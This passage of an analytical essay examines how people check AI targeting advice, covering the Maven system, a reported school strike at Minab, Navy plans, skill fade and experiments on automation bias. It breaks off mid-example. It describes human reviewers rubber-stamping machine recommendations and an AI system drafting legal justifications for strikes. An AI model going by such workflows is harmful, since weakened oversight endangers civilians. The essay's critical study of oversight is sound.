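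The Air Force may already have some evidence of how long teams take when they check a machine's advice. Henley writes that the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared people working alone with people working alongside machines. The mixed teams' total time would include any checking they did, but the figure the Air Force published was the time the machine took to make a recommendation.

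## Machine advice in wartime headquarters and the US fleet

The British and American trials did not establish how long people need to check a machine's advice. When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, American headquarters were already using such advice to choose real targets. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that Palantir makes for the Pentagon. A headquarters usually plans strikes hours or days ahead, so its staff should have far more time to check than a ship's crew with a missile 82 seconds away.

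### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance video, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and Palantir took over (Defense One, 2026). In Al-Monitor (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls the current system "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite images and intelligence about troops.

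Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop. Her account, filled in from later demonstrations and news reports, gives roughly this sequence:

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that could be military targets, and intelligence analysts review them.
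3. The staff identify and locate each object, discard any they may not lawfully attack, and rank the rest.
4. An operator moves a chosen target to a "course of action" screen, where the software recommends a weapon.
5. The request goes up the chain of command, and someone with the authority to order a strike approves or rejects it.
6. A unit fires, and analysts store their assessment of the damage in the same system.

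Much of the time saved comes from clerical work. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which took hours, according to Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*. In the same demonstration, he summed up the new process as "left click, right click, left click", according to Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. Those clicks move a target through the software, but they don't include the time someone needs to find out whether it is the right target.

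Staff can also load targets into Maven from databases of enemy sites, which armed forces often build up over years. Image recognition then plays no part in finding the target, and the entry's accuracy depends on the last person's update.

Maven also contains Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. An officer who relies on that draft to judge whether a strike is lawful is not checking the system's advice independently.

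The last steps could become more automatic. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that parts of the software can run with a person approving the target and the system connecting sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A person is still in the loop, but after that approval nobody further down the line has to look at the target again.

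### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known claim for Maven is that it lets about 20 people do the work of more than 2,000. Probasco, its main public source, writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and she writes that many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

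The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, but her paper does not name the people it quotes. It also does not define "performance" or give the number of wrong targets in either case, which matters because a cell can match another's speed and still make more mistakes.

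The two head counts may not cover the same work either. The team saw several company engineers sitting beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting their complaints, and Probasco does not say whether the 20 includes them. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, with real civilians near its targets and an enemy trying to hide. Later accounts tend to omit these caveats. A newer paper from CSET, the Georgetown research center where Probasco works, says simply that the corps did with 20 people what had required 2,000.

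Even so, a large saving in staff is plausible, because much of the earlier work consisted of copying information between systems. The effect on human judgement depends on what the Army does with the staff it frees up. Its leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. At that rate, 20 people could give each decision 72 seconds of staff time, or 36 seconds each if two people look at every target. With 2,000 people, each decision could get two hours of staff time.

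Probasco also found good evidence of calibrated trust. Soldiers who at first said the software didn't work came to rely on it, but they switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. Once, they noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. They had advantages that a wartime staff may lack. The developers were nearby, and the exercise was repeated often enough for soldiers to learn what good performance looked like.

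### The first day of the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the system helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

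Attacking a thousand targets in a day means hitting one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared targets beforehand, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent approving them. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives a better indication. People involved in an internal Pentagon review said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had also shortened the time for finalising targets.

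According to CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, wrote on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Nobody has published how many of Maven's recommendations the command rejected, so it is unclear how much difference the human decisions made.

### The school in Minab

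On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iran puts the total at 168 or more. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. According to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials intend to hold back the internal investigation's report until after the November elections but have not settled the timing. Most of what is public about decisions inside the command therefore comes from unnamed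 officials.

| Claim | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The site had visibly become a school years earlier | Satellite images, the school's website | Strong, and open to anyone to check |
| The target record still called it a Revolutionary Guard site | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Fairly strong |
| Staff loaded that record into Maven, and it came out as a recommended first-day target | People involved in the Pentagon review | Plausible, but unpublished |
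| Staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old information | Officials involved in the same review | Plausible, but unpublished |
| Commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date | Press TV, relaying CNN | Weak in this form |
| Maven malfunctioned, or picked out the school by itself | Lawmakers have asked about the second | No evidence in these accounts |

The old record is the best-established cause. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Military Times, dates the wall between the school and the base to 2013–2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. A similar failure may have occurred on the USS Gettysburg, where an operator reportedly entered a correct identification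 into a computer that never passed it on.

Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. That doesn't explain the strike on the school in Minab if the target came from a database, though it would be alarming in a system that chose targets from images alone. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, also thought the missiles had hit the target somebody had set.

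This is stronger evidence that the image recognition wasn't at fault than that people used the system properly. According to the officials, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials didn't know why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the record, they made an omission error, and the software could still have worked as its makers intended.

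Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports instead that a database contained a warning that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated, and that senior commanders bypassed it. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its summary of CNN's report needs caution. The two accounts could both be true if the warning appeared in the intelligence database but never reached the people using Maven. But they call for different remedies. Staff who wait for a warning that the system can't give need to learn what it does not check, but stopping commanders who override a warning requires someone with the authority to do so.

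The command had also lost most of the people whose job was to check targets for civilian sites such as schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the command had decided not to involve it in planning. If a specialist needed ten minutes to compare each target with recent images, a thousand targets would take 167 hours. Ten specialists working 12-hour days could finish in about a day and a half, and one would need about two weeks. The officials did not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake, but reviewers look for features such as a soccer pitch.

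After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some. This is a sensible fix, but it also makes a missed warning more dangerous, because staff now have better reason to expect the system to flag stale records.

### What the Navy plans for its fleet headquarters

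The Navy's equivalent of these headquarters is the Maritime Operations Center. Each numbered fleet has one, where staff direct campaigns at sea and manage the task forces that carry them out, according to *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, an article from the naval policy forum CIMSEC. The article argues that the volume of data now requires tools that "augment, not replace, human judgment".

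In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, told a conference near Washington that AI in the Navy's Maritime Operations Centers would create "a powerful human-machine team" able to anticipate an opponent's actions and recommend the best response (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). He presented this as something the Navy wants in the future. He said the centers already work as active warfighting headquarters, but he did not name an AI tool in use there or give any results.

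Maven's first large contract, in 2024, covered five combatant commands, which are the regional and specialist headquarters above the fleets. The Navy has also joined the Scarlet Dragon exercises. A fleet may therefore carry out a strike that Maven helped to plan, whatever software its own center has. The crew launching a Tomahawk at a set of coordinates is poorly placed to know that a wall was built there ten years earlier.

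Vernazza described two tasks that differ in how easily people can check them. An officer can verify parts of a recommended course of action, such as whether the ships have enough fuel, much as a planner could check the machine-written plans in the Air Force's DASH trials. A prediction of what an opponent will do is harder to test before the event. For instance, an officer who did not know the assumptions about a submarine in Dstl's Red Mirror could not have known when to doubt its predictions. Staff at a center that receives only the predicted move and the recommended reply will have trouble seeing which assumptions connect them.

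A fleet staff has one great advantage over a watch team in that it can often wait for another report, send an aircraft to look, or telephone someone who knows the area. It loses this advantage if it uses faster software mainly to handle more decisions in the same time.

### What a destroyer's second-in-command should demand

John Babick, writing in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* in July 2026, asks what the executive officer of a destroyer, its second-in-command, should expect from AI on board in 2027. He answers that the AI should be bounded, transparent and resilient, and that the officer should be ready for times when it isn't.

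Resilience comes first because a warship often can't rely on its satellite link. An enemy may jam it, equipment may fail, or the ship may stop transmitting to avoid revealing its position. Babick therefore wants the software to run on the ship's own computers with no outside connection, and dismisses AI that depends on remote servers as "a peacetime tool wearing a warfighting costume". That requirement would rule out a system like Maven as the main tool in a sea fight, at least in any form that needs a steady supply of outside data.

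Babick's rule makes it easy to overlook a drawback of running software locally. A ship that can't transmit or receive can't get corrections like those shore analysts sent to crews in the Red Sea, or a model retrained on other ships' data. Its software will keep working but slowly go out of date. The crew needs to know the date of the software's last update and what the opponent has changed since then.

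Babick uses "bounded" to mean that a tool should have a defined job and approved sources. He gives the example of software that could quickly find the right procedure or the nearest valve for a crew fighting a fire or a flood. It must draw only on verified technical documents and never compose new instructions, because a plausible but made-up instruction would do the most harm in an emergency. His other examples are less urgent. One tool would search years of maintenance records for signs that an engine is about to fail, and another would summarise the ship's logs so that an officer doesn't have to read 200 pages to find that two departments have the same problem.

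Transparency means that sailors can see why the software reached its answer. A maintenance tool should show the earlier faults behind a warning and the confidence level of its prediction. A summary should cite the entries it came from, though this saves time only if an officer can trust the summary after checking a few entries instead of reading all 200 pages. Transparency would also have helped with Minab. A target's entry could have shown when a person last compared it with a current photograph, which an approver could have read in two seconds.

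Babick does not ask these tools to identify aircraft or choose targets, so his standards are easier to meet than they would be in a combat information center. An engineer who doubts a warning about a turbine can usually go and inspect it, but a tactical action officer can't inspect an unknown aircraft 12 miles away.

He also asks whether sailors will trust a tool enough to use it "but not so much that they stop thinking", and whether losing it in a major battle would create a weakness that the crew has not trained for. Both questions are harder because his crews often work six hours on and six off for weeks. Tired people have good reason to let a machine do the work and little energy to practise without it.

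### Skill fade

Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. When software takes over the routine part of a job, the operator no longer repeats the steps that kept the skill sharp. The loss stays hidden while the software works. If the software fails, the operator has to do by hand a task that has become unfamiliar, and probably a difficult version of it, because equipment tends to fail or fall short in the same conditions that make the task hard.

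Officers who joined after a tool arrived may never have learned to identify tracks by hand. Occasional manual practice, as Tate and Cooke suggested in Britain, refreshes the skill of officers who identified thousands of tracks before the tool, but newer officers need a proper course.

Headquarters can lose capacity as well as skill. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, a cell that loses the software won't have the other 1,980 people to call on. Even 20 experts working by hand would have to cut the number of targets drastically. Such a headquarters needs a plan for which targets to drop, and its commanders need to have practised accepting the lower number. Otherwise they may keep up the pace by checking targets less.

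Vernazza said his Navy command had taken over basic training for ships' crews in electronic warfare, communications, intelligence and related work. He credited the change with doubling the rate at which ships coming out of maintenance completed their required missions, and with shortening some training courses by 13 weeks. He also announced a master's programme in applied AI with the Naval Postgraduate School, due to start in June 2026.

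Taylor's report gives no budget or number of places for the programme, and no test of whether operators from the shorter courses perform as well as earlier ones. The thirteen weeks cut from training may have been only waiting time, or they may have been useful practice. The Army also cut Patriot training after a success. A master's degree should help the Navy buy and manage AI sensibly, but few officers will take one. Sailors at the console need hours of work with the tool switched off, and a fleet with 18,000 unfilled posts at sea will struggle to find the time.

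The Army's training for Maven began late. Instructors took lessons from 23 to 27 February 2026, and the war started the next day. They were to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said in a U.S. Army article that units were getting Maven so quickly that instructors had to hurry to keep up. Central Command's staff may have learned the system earlier and in other ways. Eight hours is enough to teach someone the basic controls, but probably not enough to show them many cases in which the system was wrong.

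Probasco told DefenseScoop that formal training was missing because Maven was not yet a "program of record", a project with its own line in the defence budget. On 9 March, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that change and wanted it complete by the end of September. Probasco expects the change to push the armed services to organise training and maintenance. She also thinks Maven grew so quickly because it had so little structure, which also helps to explain its shortage of trained users.

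### What the rules ask of the human

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a person to approve each shot. Maven recommends targets that people then attack with ordinary missiles, so the directive's rules on weapon design give little guidance on how carefully an officer must read a recommendation.

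The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree to train the people who use such systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. By that standard, the staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence had not received enough training, whether or not the software did anything wrong.

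A United Nations group of government experts in Geneva has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The drafts covered weapons that can select and attack a target without a person stepping in, so they exclude a system that needs an officer's approval for each target, even if the officer never rejects one.

Whatever software an armed force uses, the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. UN investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do so at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The tools available partly determine what is feasible. A headquarters that can assemble a target list in minutes has time to check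 a current photograph of each site, unless it uses the time saved to add more targets.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics of these systems argue that a person who approves hundreds of machine recommendations soon stops judging them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that armed forces may give up human consideration for speed as AI tools become a normal part of military work. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says the war has amplified long-standing concerns about AI-supported targeting. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that producing targets for people to review is fundamentally different from "doing targeting off of" the platform itself, and thought Maven's new status could in theory lead to the latter.

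Defenders reply that the commander's rules, rather than the software, set the standard of care, including how many people must look at a target, how recent the photograph must be, and who may order the strike. Probasco describes Maven as helping operators decide faster within the Army's accepted doctrine and procedures. A commander can slow those procedures down whenever a target is doubtful.

Much of what officials have described about Minab supports this reply. People demanded the huge first strike, cut the civilian-harm teams, left the last specialist out of the planning and failed for years to correct the record. With stricter rules, a command using the same software might well have spared the school, and the uncorrected record could have led a command to hit it even without AI.

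But the reply leaves out the software's effect on the commander's choices. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, nobody could have ordered a first day of strikes that large before Maven, and the staff would have spent hours on lists that now take minutes. Some of that work was copying, and some was a person looking at a target and wondering about it. Once a system makes a thousand targets possible, a commander who insists on the older standard of checking has to explain why the force is hitting fewer.

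To show that approvers still exercise judgement, commanders would need to log which recommendations came from the software, how long each approver spent on them, what the approver looked at and how many the approver rejected. They could also plant a few outdated records to test whether approvers notice them, much as the DASH organisers could have planted faulty plans. Central Command was not keeping track this closely in 2024. After American strikes in Iraq that February killed a 20-year-old student, a senior official credited AI with helping to find the targets, but the command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

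## Experiments on who follows wrong machine advice

A headquarters may not learn for months whether a machine's recommendation was right, and US Central Command has not published how many recommendations its staff rejected. Experimenters choose the targets and know the answers, so they can count both the machine's mistakes and the human's. Two surveys built around the same aircraft-identification task did this in a military setting, and one tested future Army officers. Neither tested naval operators, so applying the results to a ship requires some caution.

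### A little knowledge of AI

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, in equal numbers from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected to find a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as it deserves.

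Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. An AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Afterwards, the researchers used a questionnaire to measure each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined these into one score. The two knowledge questions were hard, and only 25 people got both completely right.

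When the advice came from AI, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 percent for people further up the scale, then fell to 16 percent for those at the top. When people were scored on familiarity alone, which mostly meant having heard or read about AI, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

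These rates show how often people changed their answers. They aren't error rates, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and a change could correct a mistake or create one. The rates also fit the theory less well than they seem to. If the 20 percent rate at the bottom of the scale is a sign of wariness, the 16 percent rate at the top should be a sign of even greater wariness, yet Horowitz and Kahn describe the people at the top as the best calibrated.

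The curve is also least certain at the highest scores, because few participants scored that high. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16 percent figure is for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the same formula gives about 19 percent, almost back to the rate at the start of the curve. The unadjusted rates also fall among the highest scorers, so the bend isn't just a product of the formula.

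In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring judgement by calculating how many of the changes that followed AI advice were corrections, among people who had done badly when practising. The share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as people's background in AI increased. Someone who guessed and then changed answers blindly would be right about half the time, so the people with more background seem to have been choosing when to follow the advice.

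The survey also found that people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with "extensive testing and training". When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. They seem to have assumed that a partly trained AI is better than a partly trained analyst, although nothing in the survey gave them a reason to think so.

### West Point cadets and civilians

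For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take part, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny bonus on their marks. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

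Participants identified each aircraft by comparing its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape with a guide. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each of ten test rounds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants couldn't always check the advice against the picture.

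The advice was either right or wrong and came from an AI or a human analyst, described in the survey as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice.

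| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

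The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how the adviser was described. Across AI and human advisers, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as fully tested and 4.6 percent when the adviser was described as still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it would be a good habit in a real headquarters, where a system's test record is some evidence of its accuracy. It did not help the cadets in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

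### Two percentages for the same mistake

The adjusted figures are about twice the simple ones mainly because the two sets divide the same mistakes by different totals. The adjustment itself accounts for little of the difference.

The 3.9 percent is 20 mistakes out of all 516 rounds in which cadets received AI advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so following it could not be a mistake. If exactly half the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds, or 7.8 percent, and civilians in 143 of 796, or 18 percent. The statistical model, which used only rounds with wrong advice, gave 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians after allowing for other differences between the groups.

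The higher figures are more useful to a navy because they estimate what happens when the machine is wrong. An officer who heard that trained people follow wrong advice "4 percent of the time" might reasonably expect them to catch 96 errors in 100, but the cadets caught about 92.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figure for algorithm aversion. If cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 rounds and rejected it in 229, they rejected it almost nine times out of ten. That would be very unusual for people who answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly, because at that rate correct advice would have contradicted a cadet's first answer in only about 60 rounds.

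The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted someone as following the advice only if the person changed an answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice. The civilian figure has the same problem. So the finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time is probably weak evidence that they distrusted it. It also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

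Even a real disagreement is hard to interpret. A person may keep an answer because machines seem unreliable, or because the tail in the picture plainly matches the guide. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Their naval example, the Vincennes, has a similar weakness, because Aegis never identified the airliner and so the crew had no machine identification to reject.

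### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets expect to use it in combat. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but more sceptical about its accuracy. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

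Another possible explanation is that many of the civilians did not understand the task or try very hard. Their practice score was 52 percent with no time limit, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent.

Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. Suppose a participant believes the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own. When they disagree, one of them must be right. For a civilian who is right 52 percent of the time, the chance that it is the AI is

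(0.70 × 0.48) ÷ (0.70 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52) = 68 percent.

For the civilian, changing the answer is the better choice. For a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 41 percent, so the cadet should keep the first answer. Both would be using the AI sensibly, but the civilian would follow more wrong advice.

Careless answers could have a similar effect. A person who clicked at random both times would start with the right answer in half the rounds and switch away from it in half of those, so they would seem to follow wrong advice 25 percent of the time, more than the civilians' 18 percent.

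The researchers tried to account for such differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Cadets still had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 20 to 80 percent.

| Difference or gap | Does the regression address it? |
|---|---|
| Practice scores of 52 and 77 percent | Partly, using a score from five rounds |
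| Knowledge of AI and trust in it | Yes, as far as the questionnaires measured them |
| Age and sex | Yes |
| Surveys three years apart | No |
| Civilians from nine countries, cadets from one American academy | No |
| What sort of person applies to West Point and gets in | No |
| Omission errors | No, the survey did not measure them |
| Keeping an answer out of confidence rather than distrust | No, the model covers only wrong advice |

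Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone guessing has about a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right, so the model will classify some guessers as competent. People who did better in practice were not clearly less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. But this evidence is ambiguous, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and skilled people's first answers are right more often.

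The regression also weakens the case for AI education. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, participants with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but the regression showed no such pattern. It tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Still, the cadets had an advantage that AI knowledge, as the survey measured it, does not explain. Military training, motivation or the academy's selection of students might be the cause.

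The three-year gap may have affected the second answers, which depend on what people think of AI. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022, and someone who has seen a chatbot invent a fact may treat the next machine differently. The researchers defend the gap on the grounds that identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but that is true only of the first answer.

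A stronger study would give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group and then test everyone. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would be weaker but easier, and would at least separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of whom it admits.

The survey also favours independent judgement because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. On a watch, the machine's label is often already on the screen when the operator looks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an enemy missile and then had to find a reason to doubt it.

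Participants also could not make an omission error, because nobody asked them to find something the AI had missed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, did measure such errors. Participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and they also acted on wrong alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced the number of errors, so the software was still worth having. A person who resists wrong advice can still overlook what a machine misses, and the Gettysburg's crew mainly needed protection against that kind of oversight.

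### The better the machine, the less people check

Participants in the aircraft surveys worked for only a few rounds with an AI that was wrong half the time. A real system with that error rate would not stay in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

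Someone who checks a machine 50 times and finds it right every time sees no benefit from all that effort. When accuracy varies, the operator finds mistakes often enough to keep looking. A sailor who has used a reliable system for months may therefore follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did with a machine they had just started using.

It may take little to get people to follow wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

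| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. This result is more worrying for a navy than the civilians' scores in an unfamiliar task, because these were professionals doing their own job. The experiment was small and did not use a real AI. It also had no group that met errors from the start, so it can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed.

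Reliability may do more harm when an operator is busy or tired. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. The evidence on workload is mixed, however. In the prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions increased automation-bias errors. A watch officer late in a long attack meets all three conditions, but none of these studies tested people in that position.

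People may also respond to a safer system by taking more risks. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) calls this behavioural adaptation and gives the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. The equivalent in a headquarters would be approving more targets an hour because the software is good, leaving less time to catch its mistakes.

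None of this is a reason to prefer a less accurate machine. A navy that made its software worse to keep sailors alert would certainly cause some errors in the hope of preventing others.

### What a simulator teaches

Christianson and colleagues, two of them serving American officers, argue for introducing AI early in military training, so that operators gain confidence in it and strengthen their relationship with it through repetition. They also want operators to learn the system's limits and how people come to trust machines. They draw on aviation, where pilots learn to trust their instruments. Their article is an opinion piece and does not test the proposal.

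Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, warn that simulator training can also create "implicit trust" in automation. Their evidence comes from a study by Palbar Misas, Hopcraft, Tam and colleagues (2024), who used discussions, questionnaires and exercises in a ship's bridge simulator. Slides by Palbar Misas describe 20-minute simulator exercises on cyber-attacks. In one, the ship's satellite position slowly drifted away from its true position as the ship sailed through a traffic separation scheme, which puts ships travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes.

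According to Zhang and colleagues, 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators said they had only slight trust in the automation, but many kept relying on compromised systems in the first simulations. One reason was that an instructor had set up the equipment, and trainees rarely questioned what an instructor had prepared.

This is a problem for any study that measures trust with a questionnaire, including the British and American trials of machine advice. It is also a problem for training. A trainee who assumes the equipment works because the instructor switched it on may later assume the same about equipment the Navy has certified. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned something similar from their drills.

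The evidence against simulators is limited. It comes from civilian mariners, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people kept trusting the compromised systems or for how long. They report that 20 percent of participants were neutral about whether training improved their trust calibration and 5 percent disagreed, which suggests that most thought it had. Participants can misjudge their own improvement, as their answers about trust suggest, so their behaviour in later exercises would be better evidence.

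The content of simulator training probably matters more than the number of hours. *Check the box!*, a paper on the use of AI in hiring, cites earlier experiments in which people who had encountered system errors during training checked the system more carefully afterwards and showed less automation bias. A naval instructor could introduce such errors by letting the position drift, leaving IFF replies off the screen or giving a friendly aircraft a hostile label. The trainee should not know which exercises contain a fault, and some should contain none. If every exercise has one, trainees will learn to reject the machine's answer even when it is right.

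Even this may not be enough, because the prescribing study concludes that the remedies researchers had tested by then, including some that encouraged people to check, had little success. Checking is also harder for some operators than others. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture contained everything the participant needed, but an officer approving a target may need a photograph that the system doesn't show.

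### Counting the team's errors

Whether a better machine makes a better team depends on how much less the crew checks its advice. As an invented example, suppose a crew makes 100 decisions with a machine's advice.

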